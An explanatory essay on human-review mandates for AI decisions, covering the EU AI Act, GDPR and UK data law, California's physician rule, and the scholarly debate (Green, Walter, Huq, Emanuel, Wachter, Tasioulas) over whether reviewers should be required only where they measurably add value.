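# Should laws require human review of AI decisions only where the human measurably helps?

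## What the laws require and what it means for a reviewer to add value

A human-review mandate, often called a human-in-the-loop requirement, is a legal duty to have a person review, approve or be able to override an AI system's output in individual cases. Lawmakers have written such mandates into the rules for credit, hiring, welfare, policing, medicine and weapons. The reviewer may be a doctor, judge, caseworker, recruiter or military operator. The usual justification is that reviewers will catch the machine's mistakes. In at least some cases, researchers can test whether they do, and some scholars now propose that the duty should depend on the results.

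A woman applies online for a loan, and the bank's scoring model rates her a bad risk and recommends refusal. A clerk opens the file, reads the score, sees nothing obviously wrong and signs. In much of the world, that signature makes the refusal legally a person's decision rather than a machine's. If the bank then checked several thousand old files and found that its clerks had made decisions slightly worse when they overruled the model, should the law still require a clerk's review?

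People who write about these mandates give roughly three answers. Some would require human review only where measurements show that it improves outcomes. Others would require it whatever its effect on accuracy, because they think applicants are owed a human decision-maker or that somebody must answer for a refusal. A third group would rather regulate how reviewers do their work, or who pays for the system's mistakes, than whether a reviewer is present.

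The clerk's place in the process also matters. Engineers and lawyers distinguish three arrangements, in terms that owe much to the debate over autonomous weapons. A human in the loop must act before the decision takes effect, so no refusal goes out until the clerk signs. A human on the loop watches the software decide in real time and can halt it or reverse a result. With the human out of the loop, nobody reviews the software's refusals, except perhaps when an applicant complains. People use "human in the loop" loosely for the first two arrangements, which causes some confusion because an organisation could satisfy the EU's main provision with someone only on the loop.

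### Three kinds of mandate

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 policy documents on how people should oversee algorithms, mostly in government. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial American tools that score the risk posed by criminal defendants or the risk to children in a family. Green thinks most of these policies fail, but people who disagree can still use his way of sorting them.

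The most common type, with 20 documents, restricts decisions that an organisation makes "solely" by automated means. The model is the EU's data protection law. Kenya, Argentina, Mauritius and South Africa followed it with default prohibitions of their own, while Brazil, Uganda and others allow fully automated decisions but give the people affected certain protections. Twelve of these policies include a right to ask for a human afterwards. The word "solely" weakens these laws because, read literally, it exempts decisions with almost any human involvement. A clerk's signature may be enough, however little thought went into it.

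Fourteen documents require human discretion. For example, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision in federal cases where the impact is likely to be high. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, encouraged staff to override the computed risk when appropriate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing on the understanding that judges would exercise discretion over each score. Mandates of this type let reviewers disagree with the algorithm but don't specify when they should.

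The remaining seven documents, including a Washington State law on facial recognition, call for "meaningful" human input. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring components. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the system's output. Although this is the strictest type, all three components concern the reviewer's powers and conduct, so a reviewer could meet them all and still be wrong most of the time.

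The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude rubber-stamping, which is approving outputs without examining them. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes a person who can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect from one who just applies the system's outcome without considering whether it was appropriate. When the ICO looked at recruitment software, most employers believed their human review was meaningful, but the evidence it saw suggested otherwise.

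Automation bias is harder to spot from outside than rubber-stamping. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Green explains that psychologists separate errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice despite contrary evidence. Unlike a clerk who rubber-stamps a decision without reading the file, a clerk with automation bias might read it, notice that the payslip contradicts the score, and still go with the score.

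### The EU's AI Act

The most elaborate mandate is in the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those used in credit scoring, employment decisions, education and the administration of justice. The Act distinguishes the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the loan case, the provider might be a software firm, and the deployer is the bank.

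Article 14 binds the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. More specifically, the provider must supply it in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
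- to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias;
- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Nothing on that list requires a person to approve each loan. A supervisor on the loop would seem to meet its requirements if they understood the model, could reverse its refusals and could switch it off.

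The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which includes picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that a false match can have serious consequences for the person matched, and it lets the system's own operator be one of the two. A large exception lifts the two-person rule in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do a person the most harm in those settings.

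Article 26(2) puts the other half of the duty on the deployer, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think this split is awkward because only the provider has to enable awareness of automation bias, while the deployer controls several of its known causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as met once they have told overseers that automation bias exists. On their reading, providers should have to take measures that make the bias less likely.

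Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance consultancy, reads Article 14 in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* as a standard of capability, under which the human must be able to override the AI, not just be present. But a regulator cannot observe that ability directly. A regulator can observe procedure, such as whether somebody was assigned the role or attended the training, which Bauer regards as a poor stand-in.

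Neither article applies yet. The original date for systems such as credit scoring was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it a few days beforehand. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems on the Act's Annex III list, which includes credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and member states that had not set up their supervisory arrangements in time. The regulation did not amend Article 14.

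Under the amended transitional rules, a system already on the market before the Act's requirements for it take effect is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. So a private bank that installs a scoring model in mid-2027 and leaves its design unchanged might never have to meet Article 14 for that model.

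### Data protection law in the EU and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the older rule and the one that already applies. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, a law firm's copy of the former British version, allows fully automated decisions where they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

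The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber was penalized under Article 22 and under the separate duty to inform people about profiling. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human review, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The company has appealed. On those facts, the case is fairly clear, while the loan refusal is less clear because a clerk was involved. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A signature at the bank may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

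Britain inherited Article 22, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime built on safeguards.

Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from data about them. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C allows an organisation to automate other decisions if it tells people about them and lets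 people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. A British bank can now let a model refuse loan applicants without a clerk, provided it offers human review to those who ask, does not use sensitive data, and has a suitable legal basis. If the bank would rather keep the clerk and avoid these safeguards, the draft guidance expects the clerk to be trained, to have authority to change the decision, and to consider the relevant data in every case before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and the bank should keep a record of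 how the clerk was involved. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The same Act sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition even if nobody used the opportunity.

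### Physicians and insurance denials

American states have written a narrower kind of mandate for health insurance, where companies use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars an insurer's AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that determination, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the patient's individual circumstances. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, since no denial can lawfully go out before the professional has decided. (Colorado and California also have rules on automated employment decisions, and armed forces have their own for weapons.)

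### Whether anyone has to prove that review works

None of these texts requires anyone to show that the reviewer improves the decisions. The AI Act comes closest. It requires providers to make systems that people can "effectively" oversee, and the stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A court could perhaps interpret "effectively" as requiring a test of results, much as Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the clause on automation bias. But Article 14 sets no metric or baseline and does not require a trial.

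Under Article 15 of the Act, a provider must declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but need not declare how accurate the system is when combined with a human reviewer. California's statute similarly requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically, but not what physicians add to it. The British draft guidance calls for records of how a human took part, which would help a researcher but would not by themselves prove that the human improved the decisions. Article 22D might let a minister define meaningful involvement by reference to measured performance, though that would be a novel use of the power.

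During the legislative process, the European Parliament noted that a human in the loop is not always a feasible corrective, and it cited experiments on how people come to over-trust AI. Laux and Ruschemeier quote this passage and point out that the recitals of the final Act no longer contain it.

### Added value and assistance gain

A proper test would compare the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same or closely similar cases. Researchers call these three arrangements arms. Suppose a bank knows the right answer for 1,000 past applications. Clerks working alone get 800 right, the model alone gets 900, and clerks who see the model's recommendation and may override it get 870.

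Two comparisons are now possible, and they point in opposite directions.

*Assistance gain* = AI plus human, minus human alone = 870 − 800 = +70

*Added value* = AI plus reviewer, minus AI alone = 870 − 900 = −30

Both figures are correct, because the clerks decide better with the model than without it, but worse than the model would alone. The two figures always differ by the AI's lead over the unaided human, here 100 cases. The larger that lead, the easier it is to report a substantial assistance gain while added value is negative. This fits Green's reading of the research, which is that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but their judgments about when to depart from it are typically wrong.

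Added value is usually the relevant figure for a mandate, because if the law dropped the duty, the bank would run the model without the clerk. Assistance gain shows whether the bank should have bought the model in the first place. But where the realistic alternative to AI with review is no AI at all, for example because a legislature would otherwise ban the system, the human alone is the right baseline and assistance gain is the relevant figure.

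It helps to see where the −30 comes from. The model got 100 cases wrong. Say the clerks corrected 15 of those, a catch rate of 15 percent. It got 900 right, and the clerks changed 45 of those to wrong answers, a false override rate of 5 percent. Fifteen minus 45 is −30. For any yes-or-no decision where the measure is simple accuracy:

*added value = (AI's error rate × catch rate) − (AI's accuracy × false override rate)*

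The second term tends to be larger when the AI is accurate, because there are many more correct outputs to spoil. If a better model made only 20 mistakes in 1,000, and the clerks still wrongly overrode 5 percent of its 980 correct outputs, they would spoil 49 cases. Even if they caught all 20 of the model's errors, they would do net harm. Real clerks would probably override a better model less often, so this example illustrates the risk in the arithmetic rather than predicting what they would do.

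Whether a reviewer adds value also depends on the measure, so a claim that reviewers do or don't add value is incomplete without one. Counting right answers treats refusing a reliable borrower as exactly as bad as lending to someone who defaults, and the bank and the applicant would each object to that for different reasons. A reviewer might lower overall accuracy but still, for example, reduce the worst errors or narrow the gap in refusals between two ethnic groups.

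### What a mandate may be for

Catching errors is the easiest purpose of human review to test this way, and legislators tend to mention it first. If it were the only purpose, finding that a reviewer reliably made decisions less accurate would be a strong reason to remove the reviewer.

A mandate can also assign responsibility. When the clerk signs, the applicant, the bank's managers and eventually a court know whose decision it was. It may still be unfair to hold the clerk responsible, particularly if the clerk had little time and no real power to disagree.

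Human review can also give the applicant a hearing. She may want to explain that the missed payments date from three months in hospital, and to explain it to a person who can understand and answer. The British rights to make representations and to contest a decision seem designed for someone in her position. These rights can improve decisions, since the hospital stay is information the model lacked. They may also have value apart from better decisions, because a person can value having been heard even if she is still refused.

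The last purpose is to keep humans in control of systems that make many decisions quickly, so people need both the authority and the practical ability to stop or reverse those decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14 may reflect this purpose. The Act mentions excessive trust in the machine but not excessive distrust, which would make sense if its drafters had chosen to accept some human error to keep the power to decide from shifting to the AI. For a legislator who reasons that way, the question is whether the 30 extra mistakes in the bank's figures are too many to accept in exchange for human control.

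## The case for requiring review only where it is shown to work

In the bank's figures, compulsory review by a clerk adds 30 wrong decisions per thousand. Some of these may be loans refused to people who would have repaid, because a clerk distrusted a correct score. Supporters of an evidence-conditional rule, which would impose, keep or lift the duty of review according to measured results, think a legislature shouldn't unknowingly require review that causes such errors. Review takes time and money even when it does no harm. And once a law has named a person as the safeguard, officials have less reason to look for a safeguard that works.

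Supporters of this view agree that somebody should measure what reviewers achieve, but they differ on what should happen when a reviewer is found to add nothing or when nobody has checked.

### Testing reviewers before relying on them

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief for the German economics institute ZEW, Walter (2023) objected that the EU's draft AI Act relied on people to prevent harm without any check on whether they could. He wanted a compulsory test of human oversight for every high-risk application, as part of the conformity assessment, which determines whether a system meets the Act's requirements. In its simplest form, the test would measure the reviewer's added value by comparing outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

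Walter also wanted the tests to examine separately whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad and whether they can correct bad advice. His reason came from *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, in which participants made decisions with the help of an algorithm that sometimes gave wrong recommendations. (A credence good is something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, like some car repairs.) On their own, participants could neither identify the incorrect recommendations nor improve on them.

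The researchers then tried two remedies. Some participants received a simple explanation of how a biased algorithm worked. More of them spotted the bias, but on average their decisions got no better. Someone can know that an algorithm is biased without knowing how much to correct for it. Others received feedback on their past decisions and improved both at recognising the bias and at the task itself.

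This raises doubts about Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies heavily on overseers understanding the system and staying aware of automation bias. Those measures resemble the explanation more than the feedback. But this was one online experiment, and Walter recommends feedback mainly for stable settings, where the algorithm, the task, the process that generates the data and the human decision-maker all stay the same. A bank that updates its model every few months and waits years to learn who defaults is not a stable setting for its clerks.

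Walter accepts that reviewers sometimes succeed, and he cites a study in which people overruled many of an algorithm's erroneous recommendations in real cases. He objects that the law is written as if they succeed everywhere. The final Act does not include his test.

### Review as cover for a bad system

Ben Green, who surveyed the 41 oversight policies, draws a harsher conclusion from similar evidence. He says the vast majority of the research suggests that people cannot reliably perform any of the functions these policies give them. He also points out that governments often defend their algorithms as "evidence-based" practice but rarely cite evidence that human oversight works.

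Green argues that human-review mandates cause worse problems than wasted effort. A mandate makes a doubtful algorithm look acceptable, because legislators and the public believe somebody is checking it. The agency can then keep using a tool that may be inaccurate or biased. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed it.

*State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about the COMPAS risk tool, fits this account closely. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and referred to his COMPAS score, which rated him high risk. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the software had produced the score, because the vendor treated its method as a trade secret.

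In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The justices knew the tool had weaknesses but let judges keep using it, relying on judicial discretion. They required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry written warnings, including one that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. The warnings gave judges reasons for caution but did not indicate how much to discount a particular score. On Green's argument, the court accepted the tool because judges had discretion, though nobody had shown that this discretion corrected the tool's faults.

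Green proposes moving the checking from the individual official to the institution, in two stages. First, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing. It could not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or can't be trusted, even with a human reviewer. It would also have to provide evidence that the proposed oversight is effective and that the algorithm improves human decisions. In the second stage, the public would review the justification, and the agency would have to wait for approval before using the tool.

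Green expressly rejects leaving governments to depend on autonomous algorithms, partly because an algorithm follows predetermined rules and can't adapt to a case its designers didn't foresee. Walter misreads him by listing him among researchers who would abandon human oversight altogether. When Green finds that human reviewers perform poorly, he becomes more suspicious of the whole arrangement, including the software.

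### A right to a good machine decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concluded in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that none of four possible grounds supports a general right to have a person decide. The grounds were that human decisions are more accurate across the population, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machine decisions are insufficiently reasoned or individual, and that automation has bad effects on others. He proposed instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but thinks individual justice requires human judgment where a decision depends on ethics or context.

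A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Among applicants to whom the bank's model gives a 20 percent chance of default, about 20 percent should default. Calibration is a weak guarantee by itself, because a model that gave every applicant the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding who should get a loan. Huq means more than this statistical property, since he expects the right to cover complaints about due process, privacy and discrimination too.

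Huq's version tests the machine rather than the reviewer. He was writing mainly about decisions by the state, but the same idea can be applied to the loan. The applicant could demand a model that works properly for people like her, but not review by a clerk. If the model were faulty, the bank's first duty would be to fix it. A clerk who improved the results might still be worth employing, but only as one way to give her the accurate decision she has a right to.

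### Whether doctors make a better machine worse

The boldest version comes from medicine. In August 2026 the journal *JAMA* published an opinion article by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They think AI already rivals or outperforms licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks. The article's opening, reproduced in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, lists them:

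- eliciting medically relevant information from patients;
- establishing a differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms;
- specifying diagnostic tests;
- prescribing treatment in line with guidelines;
- managing chronic diseases.

They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care on these tasks than doctors who use AI. They expect AI alone to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures from the claim.

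Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) argues that when AI alone consistently beats people alone, it also beats the two together. It cites clinical studies and a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. It offers two explanations. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, in which doctors who rely on AI get worse at the task they are supposed to check. The article also cites chess, where by 2017 computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams.

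Emanuel put the argument more simply in an interview with Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. If AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, he said, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and the better the AI gets, the more likely it is that a correction is a mistake. The formula for added value gives the exact condition. A reviewer improves accuracy only if

*false override rate < catch rate × (AI's error rate ÷ AI's accuracy)*

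The bank's clerks caught 15 percent of the model's errors, so their review could reduce errors overall only if they wrongly overrode less than about 1.7 percent of its correct decisions. They overrode 5 percent. If an AI is right 99.9 percent of the time, a doctor who catches half its errors must wrongly override fewer than about one in 2,000 of its correct recommendations for review to help, and few people are that restrained.

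But the arithmetic doesn't make harm inevitable. A doctor who accepted nearly everything the machine suggested would correct few of its errors and introduce few new ones, so review would add almost no value. Review makes care worse only when doctors distrust the machine too much. Walter and the AI Act's drafters worry about the opposite failing, automation bias. Researchers have found both, and which one dominates probably varies with the task and the doctor. Accuracy is also only one measure, and most patients would accept several unnecessary blood tests to avoid one missed heart attack.

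Two of the authors stand to gain if regulators agree with them. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests don't affect the arithmetic, but they are a reason for caution about the 2030 forecast and about how the authors weighed a large and mixed literature.

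The authors acknowledged substantial caveats, as Medical Economics reports: most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated cases, a few recent studies still found doctors matching or beating AI, and language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing.

### How other doctors replied

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, pointed to the simulated cases and called the claim unproven. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, made a more general objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He writes that decades of work on healthcare quality have taught doctors that doing better on a measurable process, such as following a guideline, doesn't necessarily produce better care. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on the rate of treatment failure.

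That trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't establish how AI would perform alone. But Ranji's warning applies to any rule that requires human review only where evidence shows it helps. A regulator who tested doctors only on diagnostic accuracy, which is easiest to measure, could remove them for doing poorly and lose whatever they contributed to patients' trust or safety.

Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concedes more than the others. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he had ranked doctors aided by AI as the highest tier of care and AI alone as "economy class". In *On Straw Men and Doormen*, his essay answering the *JAMA* article, he agreed that AI given a curated set of facts will often outperform humans in diagnosis and management, and that doctors may get in the way when they intervene. But he questioned where the curated facts would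 come from, since patients usually don't know which details matter and somebody has to draw them out. He pointed to an Oxford study in which AI did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary.

The doorman of the title works at a hotel, and managers who replace him with an automatic door may discover only later that he also watched the street, found taxis and recognised returning guests. Wachter thinks doctors similarly do many things besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will keep valuing them. But he isn't sentimental about doctors' role as reviewers. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), he repeats the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello's question of whether it is fair to hold a doctor responsible when an AI that was right the last 20 times makes a mistake.

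Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied on 2 September, without the Khoslas, in a response that Wachter published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They argued that the Oxford study had tested the wrong thing because its participants were describing somebody else's symptoms. A participant, they said, could turn "the worst headache of my life" into "a bad headache", which a real sufferer would not do. That criticism of the study is fair, but Wachter's point still holds, because a real patient may omit a detail whose importance they don't recognise. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's better answer is that AI can ask patients about such details. They cite a study in which expert physicians judged Google's AMIE system better than doctors at taking a history from actors playing patients.

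They also cite a study of 461 real patient visits in which an AI chatted with the patients first and then recommended treatment. Doctors who had access to the AI's recommendations made worse recommendations than it did. Of the evidence in the exchange, this comes closest to measuring what the doctor adds. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the study covered only simple complaints in virtual urgent care, and that in 21 percent of cases the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, so a person still has to treat those patients.

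Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths. They cited some 12 million wrong diagnoses a year by doctors. Those help to show that AI may beat an unaided doctor, but the dispute is about whether a doctor makes the AI worse. They also compared a doctor in the loop to a person driving a car with automatic safety features instead of riding in a driverless one. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because that person is driving the car, not reviewing a machine that drives it. They also asked whether doctors' other contributions will outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping them involved, and both sides could accept that as the right question.

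The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, released its own framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), in the same week as the *JAMA* article. The framework, written with the Digital Medicine Society, presents AI as the latest in a long series of tools to which physicians have adapted while keeping their core responsibilities. Its stated objective "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2026). So the AMA could concede the argument about all five tasks without changing its position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, wrote on LinkedIn that Emanuel might be right about the tasks but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

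Whyte was less flexible about review itself. He told Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians have to be in the loop as things stand, and he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. By October the AMA had moved somewhat. It published a governance framework for agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported its position that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence. The AMA has therefore accepted, at least in principle, that evidence could justify giving AI more authority than it has now.

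### Dropping the reviewer or dropping the algorithm

Suppose a government agency had the same figures as the bank. Out of a thousand decisions, officials alone get 800 right, the model alone gets 900, and the two together get 870. The reviewers have failed the test because the model does better without them, and the agency must change something.

Emanuel's reasoning favors letting the model decide alone, which gives 900 correct decisions. So does Huq's, provided the model is well calibrated, and so does the proposal in Walter's policy brief for a mechanism to limit or prohibit human oversight where tests show that it doesn't prevent harm or makes it worse. But Green requires evidence both that the algorithm improves the officials' decisions and that the oversight is effective. The algorithm does improve their decisions, by 70 cases, but the oversight is ineffective, so Green's rule, read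 strictly, would require the agency to give up the algorithm and go back to 800, the least accurate of the three arrangements.

He would be right if the figures were different. Suppose the officials alone still get 800 decisions right, but the model alone gets 750 and the two together get 740. Added value is again negative, at −10. Dropping the reviewer would now gain 10 correct decisions, while dropping the model would gain 60. The simplest version of Walter's test compares only the results with and without a reviewer, so it can't distinguish this agency from the first one. The regulator also needs to know how well people do without the model.

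Emanuel and his co-authors build that comparison into their claim, which applies only where AI already beats doctors. In the pooled experiments they cite, adding AI improved results when the humans were better than the AI, so the second agency's pattern may be uncommon. Green still has some reason to worry about it, because he writes about courts, police and welfare offices, where he finds that algorithms have had notably high error rates. He could also reject the scoring, because a tool might predict rearrest well and still be a poor basis for setting prison sentences.

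Walter has recommended both remedies. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, he asked the EU to require randomised controlled trials of oversight, and said that a system whose biases reviewers can't prevent should not be deployed in its current form. In his policy brief, he recommended restricting the reviewer instead. The two recommendations are compatible if the first applies to bad systems and the second to good ones, though he doesn't say so.

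Often there will be no figures on whether human review helps. Green puts the burden of proof on the agency, which could not use the algorithm until it had evidence, presumably from a laboratory study or a limited pilot. Walter's test would place a similar demand on companies. In medicine the burden currently falls on anyone who wants to remove the doctor, and it is hard to meet. According to a summary of the *JAMA* article by epocrates, a medical reference service, regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and reimbursement has no category for care delivered without a clinician. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of a structure for such care tends to keep AI from being tested in real clinical settings, where studies could show whether the doctor is needed.

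## The case for requiring review whatever it does to accuracy

Walter and Emanuel would judge reviewers by their results, but other writers think that people sometimes have a claim to a human decision-maker even if a machine would decide more cases correctly. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, grant that humans can still spot some mistakes that machines miss, but expect this defence of review to weaken as machines improve. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, describes an "emerging right to a human decision maker". The arguments for such a right identify different things that people lose when a machine decides, and not all of them would require a person to review every decision.

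### A judge who can give reasons and answer for them

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas (2024) asks whether AI could replace appeal judges. He starts from a narrow idea of the rule of law, in which rules must be public, clear and fairly stable, and officials must apply the rules they have announced. He argues that these requirements matter mainly because they respect rational autonomy, the ability to step back from an impulse, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and decide. People who know the law can plan their lives around it only if judges follow it. He also holds that a decision-maker without rational autonomy can't fully respect it in others.

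An AI judge might therefore reach lawful results and still fail the litigant, who should get the reasons that actually produced the decision, and those reasons should justify it. Tasioulas gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture. It may have been right nearly every time, even though snow has nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf. Lex Machina, which forecasts American patent cases, relies on facts such as the names of the judges and law firms, so it might predict rulings very well without applying any patent law. If such a system decided a case and other software then composed a legal justification, Tasioulas would regard the justification as fool's gold, because it would not give the real reasons for the decision.

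A human judge can also commit to a decision and answer for it. Tasioulas thinks this has value even for a litigant who loses and strongly disagrees with the ruling. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas also values the reciprocity between a judge and a litigant who can both understand the law and be guided by it.

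Tasioulas's argument grew out of a 2021 lecture, and his point about explanations mainly concerned the deep-learning systems of that period. Current language models can give legal reasons in plain words and answer questions about them, so it is now harder to object that no intelligible explanation exists. But it is often still unclear whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

Tasioulas is partly answering the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. A supporter of Volokh could object that Tasioulas compares AI with an ideal judge. Real judges often can't say why they ruled as they did, and their published reasons may be rationalisations too. They can also disagree greatly with one another. Tasioulas himself repeats a finding that, in randomly allocated American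 asylum cases, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. An applicant assigned to the first judge may not feel that the system respected her as a reasoning person.

Tasioulas replies that a human judge is at least able to give honest reasons and answer for them, so people can reasonably hope for this. His earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), adds that some variation between judges is acceptable where several outcomes are equally reasonable. Neither reply helps much with the asylum figures. Equally reasonable outcomes can hardly explain a gap between 5 and 88 percent, and the possibility of a good hearing does little for an applicant whose judge has no time to give one.

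A second objection is that somebody chose to install the AI and can answer for that choice. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. The manager who bought the bank's scoring model has a diffuse responsibility to everyone it scores, whereas a person who decides one application can answer to the applicant for that decision.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't establish a right to a human decision-maker. Tasioulas says only that having a human judge has a value which better results might outweigh, and he expects the balance to vary by field. He suggests that in cancer diagnosis accuracy may be all-important, and patients may not mind where the diagnosis came from. But he thinks having a robot sentence criminals would lose something important even if its sentences were less biased. So he could accept much of what Emanuel says about diagnosis. Treatment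 is less clear, because Tasioulas also admires Plato's picture of the good doctor, who explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

### Judgment by someone who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, two American law professors, argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should themselves be subject to such decisions. They call this role-reversibility. A juror, for example, knows that she could have been the defendant. On this account, a verdict is a form of self-rule, because citizens are applying to one another rules that bind them all. A machine judge would not meet this condition, because no one can put a machine on trial or send it to prison.

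In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that this reason would still hold even if machines became demonstrably better in every utilitarian sense. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle.

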